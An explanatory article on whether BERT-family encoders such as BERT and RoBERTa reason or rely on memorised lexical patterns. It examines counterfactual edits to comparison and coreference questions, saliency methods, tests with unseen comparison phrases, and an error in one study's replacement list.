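# Do BERT-family encoders reason or memorise lexical patterns? Out-of-distribution tests and what they show

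## What BERT-family encoders are and what would count as reasoning

BERT is a neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2018 for tasks such as answering questions about a passage or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT and its close relatives, including RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa, make up the BERT family. In 2018, several BERT models combined outscored people on a widely used reading test. Such scores don't show how the models reach their answers. They may have learned operations, such as comparing two dates or drawing a conclusion from a rule, or they may have learned which words tend to go with which answers. Much of the debate is about how the models perform when the words change. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, found that models which coped well with "older" and "younger" did much worse with comparison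 words absent from their training.

### How an encoder learns a task

BERT is an encoder, a transformer (the network design behind most language models) that reads its whole input at once. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then recomputes every token's vector using the tokens before and after it. A decoder-only model, such as GPT, computes each token's vector without using later tokens, which suits a system that writes text one token at a time.

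Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, tested how much reading in both directions helps a model. They trained two models of the same size on the same text, one reading in both directions and the other only left to right, and tested both on questions about a passage. The two-way model scored 87.9 out of 100 and the left-to-right model 77.8. Part of that gap came from the form of the task, because the model has to mark words in the middle of a text and a left-to-right model does so without seeing the words that follow. Adding a small two-way network on top raised the left-to-right model's score to 84.9.

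Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no labelled data. BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. 15% of the tokens are picked at random, and the network has to predict the originals. Of the picked tokens, 80% are replaced by a mask symbol, 10% are replaced by a random token and 10% are left unchanged. This mix is meant to keep the network from depending on the mask symbol, which never appears in the later stage. BERT was also trained on a side task, judging whether two stretches of text followed each other in the source. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) dropped the side task, trained for longer on ten times as much text and picked new tokens to mask each time a sentence was reused. RoBERTa kept BERT's architecture, so its better scores came from these changes in training.

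Training BERT to fill in masked words rewards it for using any cue that helps predict the missing word. Helwe, Clavel and Suchanek (2021), in *Reasoning with Transformer-based Models*, give an example in which BERT completes "The iPhone is produced by" with "Apple", but changes its answer to "Samsung" when the word "Samsung" is placed before the sentence. BERT can use both a fact about the iPhone and a nearby company name as evidence, and in this case the nearby name had more influence on its prediction.

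In the second stage, fine-tuning, the pretrained network trains further on labelled examples of one task. Fine-tuning updates all its parameters (110 million in the smaller of the two main BERT models, 340 million in the larger) and adds only a small output layer.

The answer to an extractive question is a span of the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 such questions, collected from crowd workers. In one example, the passage states that precipitation "falls under gravity", the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". BERT receives the question and passage as a single sequence. The output layer consists of two vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. If Tᵢ is the network's final vector for token i, the probability that the answer starts at token i is exp(S·Tᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(S·Tₖ)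 over all tokens k. The formula for the end is the same, with E in place of S. A span from token i to token j scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the span with the highest score is the answer.

The model therefore marks an answer in the text instead of writing one. To answer "Which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*?", it has to mark one of the two titles, but it doesn't have to produce a date or state a comparison. Any reasoning has to happen inside the network and can't be observed from a score. Picking a title at random would also be right about half the time.

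Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a corpus built from photo captions. In one example, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport", and the correct label is entailment. The other two labels are contradiction and neutral. For this task, BERT's output layer converts the final vector of a special token at the start of every input into one score per label.

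For NLI the usual measure is accuracy, the share of labels a model gets right. Extractive answers need something finer, because two people may mark slightly different spans. Exact match gives a point only if the model's span equals a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, combining precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model found). Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a disagreement between "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the longer phrase is the reference. Their scoring ignores "the", which leaves it with four words:

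precision = 2/2 = 1; recall = 2/4 = 0.5

F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67; exact match = 0

If a question has several reference answers, its F1 is the highest score the prediction gets against any of them. The F1 of a test set is the average over its questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Three things that go by the name of memorising

A model may answer a question by recalling a training example. For instance, it may have stored the answer to a particular question about two films. Recall alone does not let it answer questions that were not in its training data.

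A model may also link a word to a label. Hypotheses that contain "sleeping" are often contradictions in the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, call this heuristic memorisation and distinguish it from example-level memorisation, the recall of single examples. They forced example-level memorisation by shuffling the training labels, so that a network could fit them only by rote. They forced heuristic memorisation with, among other things, film reviews in which words like "good" and "awful" revealed the label. In networks that had learned such a heuristic, each neuron's activity varied little from input to input, and the neurons behaved much like one another. Activity varied widely in networks that had memorised examples, and their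 neurons had little in common.

The claim about BERT-family encoders is that a model performs the right operation only when certain words trigger it. Such a model picks the film with the smaller year when it reads "earlier" and the film with the larger year when it reads "later", but it has no such routine for "longer ago". Ray Choudhury and colleagues have this possibility in mind when they write that a model could have memorised both the answer and the strategy for finding it "for some limited set of examples".

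Each of these habits needs a different test to expose it. A model that recalls examples fails on new questions. A model that ties "earlier" to whichever film the question names last fails once the order of the names stops matching the order of the dates. A model with a word-triggered comparison handles new films and new dates in any order, and it also handles "later" in place of "earlier" if training contained both words. Only an unfamiliar trigger word exposes it. Saying that such a model memorises is therefore a milder criticism than it sounds, because the model can perform part of the operation. The criticism is also harder to prove, because a model could fail on an unfamiliar word simply because it doesn't know the word.

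A "lexical pattern" is a learned link between particular words, or word overlap, and an answer. The link holds in the training data but is not the rule that makes the answer correct. The term covers both links between words and labels and operations triggered by words.

### Three uses of "counterfactual"

Most of the tests work by editing questions, and the literature calls the edited questions counterfactual. The word has two other uses close by.

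Here, a counterfactual perturbation mainly means a small edit to an input that changes its correct answer. For example, if a question asks whether *The Mask of Fu Manchu* (1932) or *Blind Shaft* (2003) came out earlier, replacing "earlier" with "later" changes the answer from the first film to the second.

"Counterfactual" can also describe a premise contrary to fact, as in "If *Blind Shaft* had come out in 1930, which film would be the earlier one?" To answer, a model has to set aside what is true and reason from what is supposed. Both uses appear in *CORE* (2022), which presents a method for generating edited training data and cites CRASS, a benchmark for "counterfactual reasoning" in large language models.

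Finally, a counterfactual explanation has the form "had X not occurred, Y would not have occurred". Ray Choudhury and colleagues use edited questions as evidence for such explanations. In their version, had the model not relied on a certain piece of information, it could not have answered both the original question and the edited one correctly. This inference depends on the assumption that the model could not have reached both answers another way.

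Definitions of a counterfactual example also differ over whether the correct answer or the model's prediction has to change. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, define it as the smallest edit that changes the model's prediction. This definition excludes edits that reverse the correct answer but leave the prediction unchanged, which are the cases a test of reasoning is meant to find.

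Researchers also disagree about how to classify contrast sets. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed them as a supplement to ordinary test sets. A dataset's creators make small, meaningful edits to some of its test items that "(typically) change the gold label", which is the recorded correct answer. Ray Choudhury and colleagues distinguish their own edits from contrast sets because theirs *must* change the correct answer. Wang and colleagues count contrast sets among hand-made counterfactuals, as does *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021).

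Gardner and colleagues' paper supports both readings. Their formal definition admits any sample of inputs close enough to the original, but they also write that the purpose of a contrast set requires edits that change the gold label. In practice the dispute is mostly about the name, because their own edits include "longest" for "shortest" and "earlier" for "later", nearly the same swaps that Ray Choudhury and colleagues made.

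### A criterion in three parts

Ray Choudhury and colleagues think the question "does the model understand language?" too vague to test. They ask instead whether a model reaches its output by valid strategies, and they propose that a system has human-level competence at a task if and only if it meets three conditions:

- it performs the task correctly;
- it does so by relying mainly on information that a competent human speaker would also find relevant;
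- it does so consistently, under shifts in the data that would not trouble such a speaker.

A model can meet the condition about relevant information without thinking like a person. A system that predicted patients' health from drug interactions nobody had noticed would meet it, because experts would accept the interactions as relevant once they knew of them. The system would fail the condition if it based its predictions on the release dates of Marvel films.

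To apply the condition, someone has to specify the relevant information beforehand. For the film question, Ray Choudhury and colleagues list three steps. The reader first interprets the question, recognising that it concerns two films and asks which has the earlier release date. The reader then matches the titles in the question with those in the passage and finds the years beside them. Finally, the reader takes the minimum of 1932 and 2003, which is 1932, so the answer is *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. Ray Choudhury and colleagues grant that these steps only approximate how people read, but they are specific enough for a model to fail them.

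Accuracy on a held-out set is relevant only to the condition that the model performs the task correctly. A held-out set consists of examples kept back from training, and dataset builders usually create it by splitting one collection at random. The test examples are then in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training examples and share the same kinds of wording and the same accidental patterns. Gardner and colleagues cite the finding that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples in either the training or the test set of Bowman and colleagues' corpus. One example in that corpus pairs a premise about a man inspecting a uniform with the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". A model can correctly label this pair a contradiction without using the premise.

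Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, measured this effect by training an older type of network on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 69% of the test set correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing among three evenly balanced labels. The network could not judge whether a hypothesis followed from a premise it had not seen, so its accuracy above chance came from accidents of wording. BERT exploits such accidents too. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, report a case in which BERT came within three points of human performance, largely by using the word "not" as a cue, and fell to chance once the experimenters removed such cues.

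Testing for consistency requires out-of-distribution examples, which differ from the training data. A test should state how they differ, because models handle some differences much better than others. MultiNLI, an NLI collection described in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), covers ten genres of English but has training data for only five. Its "matched" test set uses those five genres, and its "mismatched" set uses the other five. In 2018 the larger BERT scored 86.7% on matched examples and 85.9% on mismatched ones. The change of genre lowered its accuracy by less than a point, so the trouble with unfamiliar comparison words cannot be a general weakness with anything new.

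The criterion also limits which shifts count, since a test is fair only if competent people still do well on it. Human performance on the shifted items should therefore be measured. Gardner and colleagues answered items from four of their contrast sets themselves. On film reviews they did about as well as on the originals (93.9% against 94.3%), but on questions about who or what a passage refers to, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4. Part of a model's loss on such a set may therefore reflect harder questions.

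A model can pass any number of tests without fully meeting the criterion, because the tests cover only the changes that someone thought to try. Gardner and colleagues point out that their contrast sets have only negative predictive power, since nobody can write out every input near a given example. This means that a failure can show that a model lacks the general operation, but a success can't show that the model has it.

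## Changing the correct answer with words seen in training

One way to test whether a model uses the word "earlier" is to replace it with "later" and see whether its answer changes. Ray Choudhury and colleagues did this in 2022 with questions about dates and ages, and they made a comparable edit to passages that require working out whom a pronoun refers to. All the comparison words they used occur in the training data.

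### The step under test

For the question about *Blind Shaft* and *The Mask of Fu Manchu*, the expected steps are to interpret the question, match the titles to the passage and compare the years. Ray Choudhury and colleagues write the interpretation almost like a database query, in which "came out" stands for a relation between a film and its release date. The matching step is slightly harder than it looks because the passage never uses the words "came out" and only describes *Blind Shaft* as "a 2003 film".

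The study also examines coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing. In the example, a passage introduces Barack Obama as the 44th president and continues "He was born in Hawaii". To answer "Who was born in Hawaii?", a reader finds the sentence that mentions the birth and then links its subject, "He", to Barack Obama.

Both edits target the last step, comparing the dates or resolving the pronoun. Ray Choudhury and colleagues chose this step because a model can't do it properly without the earlier ones, and because editing the matching step would test little in this data, where most names look the same in the question and the passage. The drawback is that a wrong answer after an edit doesn't show which step went wrong.

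### The questions

The comparison questions came from two collections built on Wikipedia. *HotpotQA* (2018) introduced its comparison questions to test whether systems can extract properties of things from text and compare them. For *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), Ho, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the names in HotpotQA's 17,456 comparison training questions with labels and based their own templates on the resulting patterns. A program then filled the templates with pairs of people, films or other entities of the same kind, producing questions such as "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?"

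Ray Choudhury and colleagues selected the two collections' comparison questions that contain a comparative adjective or adverb, about 23,000 for training and 3,000 for validation. They cut each passage down to the two or three sentences needed for the answer, because they weren't testing whether a model can find those sentences. Only six comparison words occur in the sample: "earlier", "later", "first", "more recently", "older" and "younger". Templates are a likely reason the vocabulary is so small. Questions with "earlier", "first" or "older" require the smaller date, and those with the other three words require the larger one.

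For coreference, the study used Quoref, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs of roughly 380 tokens each. Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) built it by asking crowd workers to find expressions in a paragraph that refer to the same thing and to write a question whose answer depends on knowing that they do. Workers could submit a question only if a BERT model trained on SQuAD got it wrong. Quoref has 19,399 training questions and 2,418 validation questions. Dasigi and colleagues read a sample of 100 questions and judged that 78 require coreference. The other 22 include "Which city was bombed?", asked about a paragraph that mentions only one city, Bristol.

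### The two edits

In the comparison questions, "earlier" and "later" replace each other, as do "older" and "younger". "First" becomes "later", and "more recently" becomes "earlier". Each replacement is one of these six terms, and the passage does not change.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues edited passages for coreference questions by hand, because these questions have no single word to reverse. They used an automatic tool to find the chain of expressions that refer to the relevant person or thing, and kept the 1,329 validation questions whose chain contained the answer. They then edited the passages for 100 of these. In one original passage, the composer Górecki talks about a grandfather in Dachau and an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt at Auschwitz. The edited passage gives Górecki a nephew named Mike Wazowski and says the aunt was Wazowski's,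 so the answer to the same question is now "Wazowski". Górecki's name is still in the passage, so a model that picks the most prominent name will get the new version wrong.

The coreference edit is more disruptive than the date edit. It adds a new person to a paragraph written without them, whereas swapping "earlier" for "later" produces the kind of question the model saw many times in training. A larger drop on coreference therefore doesn't by itself show that the models are worse at resolving pronouns than at comparing dates.

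### Results for comparison

Ray Choudhury and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on each kind of question. The table gives the encoders' F1 scores from 2022, with the largest models at the top.

| Model | Comparison, original | Comparison, edited | Coreference, original | Coreference, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
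| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

A model that ignored the comparison word would mark the same title in both versions of a question. It would be right at most once per pair, so its two scores could add up to no more than about 100. RoBERTa-large's scores add up to 198.3, so it must have answered at least about 98% of the pairs correctly both times. The same calculation gives at least 90% for BERT-base. This treats F1 as the share of correct answers, and on comparison questions F1 and exact match differ by less than two points. The four larger models clearly use the comparison word, and habits such as marking the title the question names last can't explain their scores. Size alone doesn't determine how many points a model loses after the swap, since BERT-medium lost 0.9 and BERT-large lost 5.8.

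BERT-small's scores add up to only 113.5, which another result from the study helps to explain. On the original questions, BERT-small had an exact match of 87% when the comparison word was "earlier", "first" or "older", and 28% with the other comparison words. Those three words are 2.1 times as frequent in the training data as the rest. BERT-small seems to have picked the earlier date most of the time, whichever word the question contained. If the rarer words had merely confused it, it would have scored about 50% on them by guessing.

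This habit can account for nearly all of BERT-small's drop. The swap turns each question with a common word into one with a rare word, and the reverse. Suppose the test questions have the same mix of words as the training data, 2.1 to 1. The expected scores are then:

original: (2.1 × 87 + 1 × 28) / 3.1 ≈ 68

edited: (1 × 87 + 2.1 × 28) / 3.1 ≈ 47

The reported scores are 68.2 and 45.3. BERT-small therefore did about as well on each word after the swap as before, and its average fell because the edited set contains more of the words it can't handle.

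Passing the swap is weaker evidence that a model can compare in general, because a model with a separate routine for each of the six words would also pass.

### Results for coreference

On coreference, every model lost more than 20 F1 points. Ray Choudhury and colleagues report that RoBERTa-large lost 21.3 points, or 24% of its original score, and BERT-large lost 35.4 points, or 40%. The three smaller models lost more than half of their original scores.

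The 100 passages were easier than average before the edit. RoBERTa-large scored 92.0 on the originals but 82.1 on the full validation set, and the gap was wider for the other models. Requiring the tool's chain to contain the answer may have favoured simple cases.

How precise can a result from 100 questions be? If each question counts as right or wrong, the standard error of RoBERTa-large's edited score is

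√(0.707 × 0.293 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the score on a much larger set of such questions would probably lie between 62 and 80. The margin on the loss of 21.3 points depends on how far the mistakes before and after the edit fall on the same questions. It comes to between 8 and 11 points. The loss is real, then, but its true size could be anywhere from about 10 points to about 32. The edited scores of the three smaller models (39.2, 35.8 and 29.4) are too close together for 100 questions to rank them reliably.

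These margins cover only chance variation among passages edited in the same way. Results on other researchers' edits suggest how much the editing method matters. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues wrote 700 edited versions of Quoref test questions. XLNet, another pretrained transformer, fell from 70.5 to 55.4 on them, and it got both the original question and all its edited versions right for only 29.9% of the originals. In *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) ran RoBERTa-large on the same 700 questions, and it scored 70.0, against 79.7 on the ordinary test set. RoBERTa-large lost about 10 points on Gardner and colleagues' edits and 21 on another team's, though from different starting points.

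People also did somewhat worse on the Quoref edits by Gardner and colleagues, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues report no human scores for their edits, so harder passages may account for some of the 21 points. Harder passages seem very unlikely to explain BERT-large's 35-point loss, unless the handmade passages are far more confusing than the Górecki example suggests.

Wu and colleagues also had a student write 200 new questions about existing Quoref passages. The student had to link an expression to a more informative one in a different sentence, such as a pronoun to a name. RoBERTa-large scored 64.4 on these questions, 15 points below its score on the ordinary validation set. The passages were unedited, so an awkward inserted sentence can't explain the drop.

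### The search for the shortcut

If the models don't resolve the pronouns, they must reach their original scores some other way, possibly by favouring prominent entities. When Dasigi and colleagues trained BERT on Quoref passages without the questions, it reached an F1 of 25.6 on the validation set, almost always by choosing the entity the passage mentions most often. With the questions restored, BERT scored 65.0. The first or most frequent entity was the answer to 51% of the questions it then got right, compared with 12% of those it got wrong. This is what one would expect if BERT favoured such entities, but favouring them can't be its whole strategy, because nearly half of its correct answers were other entities.

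Models may also answer by matching the question to a single sentence. Wu and colleagues trained a model on only the sentence most similar to each question, so that it could not learn to connect a pronoun with a name elsewhere in the passage. It solved 50.7% of the Quoref validation set. The same method solved only 9.9% of the questions they had generated from a standard coreference corpus, so Quoref is unusually easy to solve this way. RoBERTa-large, trained on full passages, scored 90.0 on the Quoref questions that the single-sentence model could solve and 69.0 on the rest.

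In the earlier paper *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) replaced every pronoun in the passages with a random string of the same length. A fine-tuned BERT still answered 55% of Quoref's validation questions correctly, down from 66% with the pronouns in place. They then set aside the questions that could still be answered after this change. On the remaining 44%, BERT had an exact-match score of 31% with the pronouns intact, or about 14% of the whole set. Roughly a fifth of its correct answers therefore depended on the pronouns.

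That fraction may understate BERT's use of coreference. The random strings did not replace noun phrases such as "her mother", and Dasigi and colleagues found that 54% of their sample requires linking such a phrase to a name. A random string before a verb is also fairly easy to recognise as a stand-in for "he" or "she".

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried to write the shortcut as an explicit procedure. It selects the sentence closest to the question and then marks a named entity of the type the question calls for, such as a place for "where". They trained a separate classifier to predict the type, and it was right 85.7% of the time. Of the four ways they tried to choose the sentence, counting the words each sentence shared with the question worked best, with an F1 of 21.5. Taking the first sentence gave 12.3. On SQuAD, the best version scored 26.7, about the same as a comparable heuristic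 in earlier work, so the procedure was probably not badly built.

BERT-small, the weakest of the five encoders, scored 50.9 on the Quoref validation set. It must have been using a better heuristic than this one, or several heuristics together, but the study did not find out which. The single-sentence model of Wu and colleagues did about as well as BERT-small, but it is a neural network too, and nobody knows what rule it learned. Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that people may not be able to recognise a weak model's strategy at all. The evidence that the models take shortcuts on coreference is therefore mainly their failures after edits and how much they can do without the relevant words.

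### Saliency scores

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also computed saliency scores, which estimate how much each input token influenced a model's output. In principle, these can show whether a model used the comparison word in a question, without anyone editing the question. They used two saliency methods, both applied to the score a model gives to the token where its answer starts.

Occlusion replaces one token with the mask symbol and measures how much the start score changes. If masking "earlier" greatly changes the start score for "The" in *The Mask of Fu Manchu*, "earlier" gets a high saliency.

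Integrated Gradients works with the model's derivatives. It begins with a baseline input made of mask symbols and moves in a straight line to the real input, adding up how steeply the start score F responds to each token's vector on the way. For token i, with vector xᵢ in the real input x and x′ᵢ in the baseline x′, the standard formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The result for each token is a vector, which Ray Choudhury and colleagues reduced to one number by taking its length. They had compared three ways of doing this by splitting the tokens at random into two groups, whose saliency should not differ. With vector length, a statistical test found a difference in 5.2% to 7.3% of cases, close to the 5% expected by chance. The other two methods gave false positives in 11.3% to 28.9% of cases.

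For each question, they then compared the saliency of tokens that should matter with that of tokens that should not. In a comparison question, the comparison word should matter and words such as "which" should not. The test leaves out the titles and the verbs. In a coreference question, the tokens that should matter are the expressions in the relevant chain, such as "Barack Obama" and "He". An edit and a saliency method "align" on a question if the model answers both the original and edited versions correctly and the tokens that should matter have a significantly higher average saliency than those that should not. The alignment score is the percentage of questions on which they align.

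| Model | Comparison, Integrated Gradients | Comparison, Occlusion | Coreference, Integrated Gradients | Coreference, Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT-large | 34.1 | 65.9 | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 69.0 | 21.4 | 42.9 |
| BERT-medium | 82.2 | 42.0 | 81.8 | 36.4 |
| BERT-small | 86.3 | 16.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |

Occlusion tends to give higher scores to the larger models and Integrated Gradients to the smaller ones, though both methods give BERT-base a high score on comparison.

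The alignment percentages seem to cover only the pairs a model got right both times. They can't be shares of all the questions, because BERT-small has an alignment of 83.3% on coreference but an F1 of 29.4 on the edited passages, which is too low for it to have answered 83% of the pairs correctly. Few coreference pairs were answered correctly both times. The five models' percentages fit totals of 33, 24, 14, 11 and 6 pairs, or multiples of these, so BERT-small's 83.3% may mean five pairs out of six.

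For comparison questions, this restriction makes it possible to check the saliency methods. In every pair that counts, only the comparison word changed and the model switched to the other answer, so the word must have influenced the answer. Yet both methods often missed this influence. Integrated Gradients singled out the word in only about a third of RoBERTa-large's pairs, and Occlusion did so in only a sixth of BERT-small's.

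The procedure may cause some of these misses. The comparison word is usually a single token, which gives a statistical test little data. Occlusion may also miss the word in BERT-small, because if the model picks the earlier date by default, masking "earlier" will hardly change its answer, even though replacing the word with "later" would.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues consider two explanations for the opposite rankings but don't settle on one. Integrated Gradients may not capture how the models work. Or it may be accurate, and the smaller models do worse because they give more weight to the comparison words. They cite BERT-small's scores of 87% and 28% in support of the second explanation, since a model can rely heavily on "earlier" and "older" without being able to compare.

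Larger models appear to rely more on the right words when measured with Occlusion, but less when measured with Integrated Gradients. The saliency scores therefore add little evidence that the larger models use the comparison word, and that claim depends on the swaps.

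## Repeating the test with comparison words absent from training

A model with a separate routine for each of the six familiar comparison words should fail on one it never saw in training. In 2022, Ray Choudhury and colleagues repeated the test with phrases such as "less old" and "longer ago". All five encoders scored 11 to 40 points lower than on the original questions. The claim that they memorise lexical patterns rests mainly on this result. But the published list of replacements contains an error, which may have caused some correct answers to be marked wrong.

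### The new phrases

Ray Choudhury and colleagues reason that people can separate comparing from the words that express it, so someone who can say which of two people is "younger" can also say which is "more junior". To test whether the encoders can do this, the researchers replaced each comparison word with a phrase meant to have the opposite meaning that did not occur in the training data. They left the passage unchanged, so the correct answer should have changed to the other name or title.

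| Word in the original question | Replacements |
|---|---|
| older | less old, more junior, less mature, less grown-up |
| younger | more old, less junior, more mature, more grown-up |
| earlier | subsequently, thereafter, less recently |
| later | less recently |
| first | less recently |
| more recently | less recently, longer ago |

Some of these phrases are newer to the models than others. "Junior", "mature" and "subsequently" are not among the six comparison words in any form. "Less recently" shares a word with "more recently", but a model has to interpret "less" correctly. Five of the twelve different phrases begin with "less". A model could therefore fail because it doesn't connect "junior" with age, or because it doesn't apply "less" to the word that follows.

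Ray Choudhury and colleagues had the models answer the questions from the same short passages as before. They also tested them on full paragraphs, to see whether the additional text would distract the models.

### Results

The table gives the F1 scores from 2022. "Familiar" refers to the swaps among the six words seen in training, and "unseen" to the new phrases.

| Model | Short, original | Long, original | Short, familiar | Long, familiar | Short, unseen | Long, unseen |
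|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 96.4 | 77.2 | 74.8 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 98.0 | 93.1 | 90.8 | 68.7 | 67.5 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 97.0 | 91.8 | 86.8 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 86.3 | 64.4 | 66.3 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 68.3 | 45.3 | 47.6 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

With short passages, RoBERTa-large scored 22 points lower on questions with unseen phrases than on the original questions, and BERT-base scored 40 points lower. Ho and colleagues, whose collection supplied some of the questions, checked 100 of their training examples and found that the Wikipedia text did not match the recorded fact in eight. Faulty source data can't explain losses of this size, because all three versions of a question use the same passages and RoBERTa-large answered the original version almost perfectly.

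Longer passages made the familiar swaps harder for most models. BERT-medium's score, for example, fell from 96.5 to 86.3. On the unseen phrases, no model's score changed by more than 2.4 points, and the three smaller models scored slightly higher with the longer text. Having to find the dates in a longer text therefore explains little of the models' difficulty with the unseen phrases.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues write that larger models generalise better, citing losses of 2% for RoBERTa-large, 8% for BERT-large and 29% for BERT-small. These percentages don't match the results for unseen phrases. The next table compares them with losses calculated from the F1 scores, each as a share of the original score.

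| Model | Loss given in the text | Long, familiar | Short, unseen | Long, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 2% | 2.3% | 22.3% | 24.2% |
| BERT-large | 8% | 7.3% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| BERT-small | 29% | 30.3% | 16.3% | 13.9% |

The closest match is with familiar words in long passages, although two of the three figures are off by about a point. RoBERTa-large lost more than a fifth of its score on unseen phrases, so the 2% does not measure their effect.

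On the unseen phrases, the two largest models score highest, but scores don't consistently rise with size among the smaller ones. BERT-medium beats the larger BERT-base by about six points in both settings. BERT-base is only a point ahead of BERT-small, which it beat by 30 points on the original questions. RoBERTa-large scores 7 to 9 points higher than BERT-large, although the two are similar in size.

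The six-point gap between BERT-medium and BERT-base could be chance if the test was small. Ray Choudhury and colleagues don't report how many questions they edited. If they edited all of their roughly 3,000 validation questions, the standard error of each score is below one point and the gap is real. With 100 questions, the standard error would be about five points, and a six-point gap could easily be chance.

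### The inference to memorised patterns

The familiar swaps showed that the four larger models can find the two dates and pick the right one. When the question says "longer ago", the dates are still there and only the phrase is new, so a model that had learned to compare dates in general should be able to do so here too. Ray Choudhury and colleagues take the losses to suggest that the models "memorize specific lexical patterns" instead of learning a more general skill.

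This argument depends on the models having learned what the new phrases mean. A model that can find the smaller of two dates will still fail on "longer ago" if it hasn't learned that the phrase means the smaller one. The experiment lacked the additional controls needed to distinguish this failure from an inability to compare the dates.

Even without such controls, the scores raise questions about what the models were doing when they gave answers marked wrong, which a single average can't show, and about whether those answers were actually wrong.

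### How a model can score 50

Ho and colleagues left out pairs with equal dates, so only one of the two names or titles in each question is correct. A model that guesses between them will score about 50%, so BERT-base's 58.1% on the unseen phrases is only about 8 points better than guessing.

Suppose that a model either understands a question and answers it correctly, or doesn't and guesses. If it understands a share x of the questions, its score is x + (1 − x)/2, which means that x is twice the score minus 1. For RoBERTa-large with short passages,

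x = 2 × 0.772 − 1 ≈ 0.54

The same calculation gives 0.37 for BERT-large, 0.29 for BERT-medium, 0.16 for BERT-base and 0.14 for BERT-small. On this reading, RoBERTa-large understood more than half of the questions even though their phrases were absent from its fine-tuning data. It would have learned the phrases' meanings in pretraining and connected them with a comparison it learned in fine-tuning. "Memorised lexical patterns" would then describe BERT-base fairly but exaggerate the case for RoBERTa-large.

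Models that fail can also consistently choose the wrong answer instead of guessing. In training, "recently" occurs as a comparison word only in "more recently", which calls for the later date. A model that has linked "recently" to the later date may also pick that date for "less recently". It would then get nearly all such questions wrong, whereas guessing would get half of them right.

The following table shows three imaginary models that each average 50% on questions about people's ages. In this example, each phrase occurs equally often and the answer key is correct.

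| Imaginary model | more mature | less mature | more junior | less junior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Knows the adjectives but ignores "less" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always picks the earlier birth date | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

These models have different faults. The first can't interpret the phrases. The second associates "mature" with age and "junior" with youth, and can compare, but it responds to one word of the phrase and overlooks the other, which is a lexical pattern in a strict sense. The third ignores the phrase and falls back on a default way of answering, much as BERT-small seems to have done with the familiar words.

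Telling the three models apart requires a score for each phrase, because the second and third do equally well on "mature" and differ only on "junior". Ray Choudhury and colleagues report only one score per model and passage length for the unseen phrases. They did split BERT-small's results on the original questions into two groups of words, and this breakdown showed its preference for the earlier date.

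### Replacements that keep the original answer

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reproduces a comparison question from *HotpotQA*, the other source of the test questions: "Which magazine was started first Arthur's Magazine or First for Women?" *Arthur's Magazine* began in 1844 and *First for Women* in 1989, so the answer is *Arthur's Magazine*. The replacement list changes "first" to "less recently", which means the same thing here, so the answer stays the same when the edit should have reversed it.

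Replacing "earlier" with "less recently" does not reverse the answer either. The other two replacements for "earlier", "subsequently" and "thereafter", do reverse it, as does every replacement for the remaining four words. The faulty entries appear in both the preprint and the version Ray Choudhury and colleagues published in the conference proceedings.

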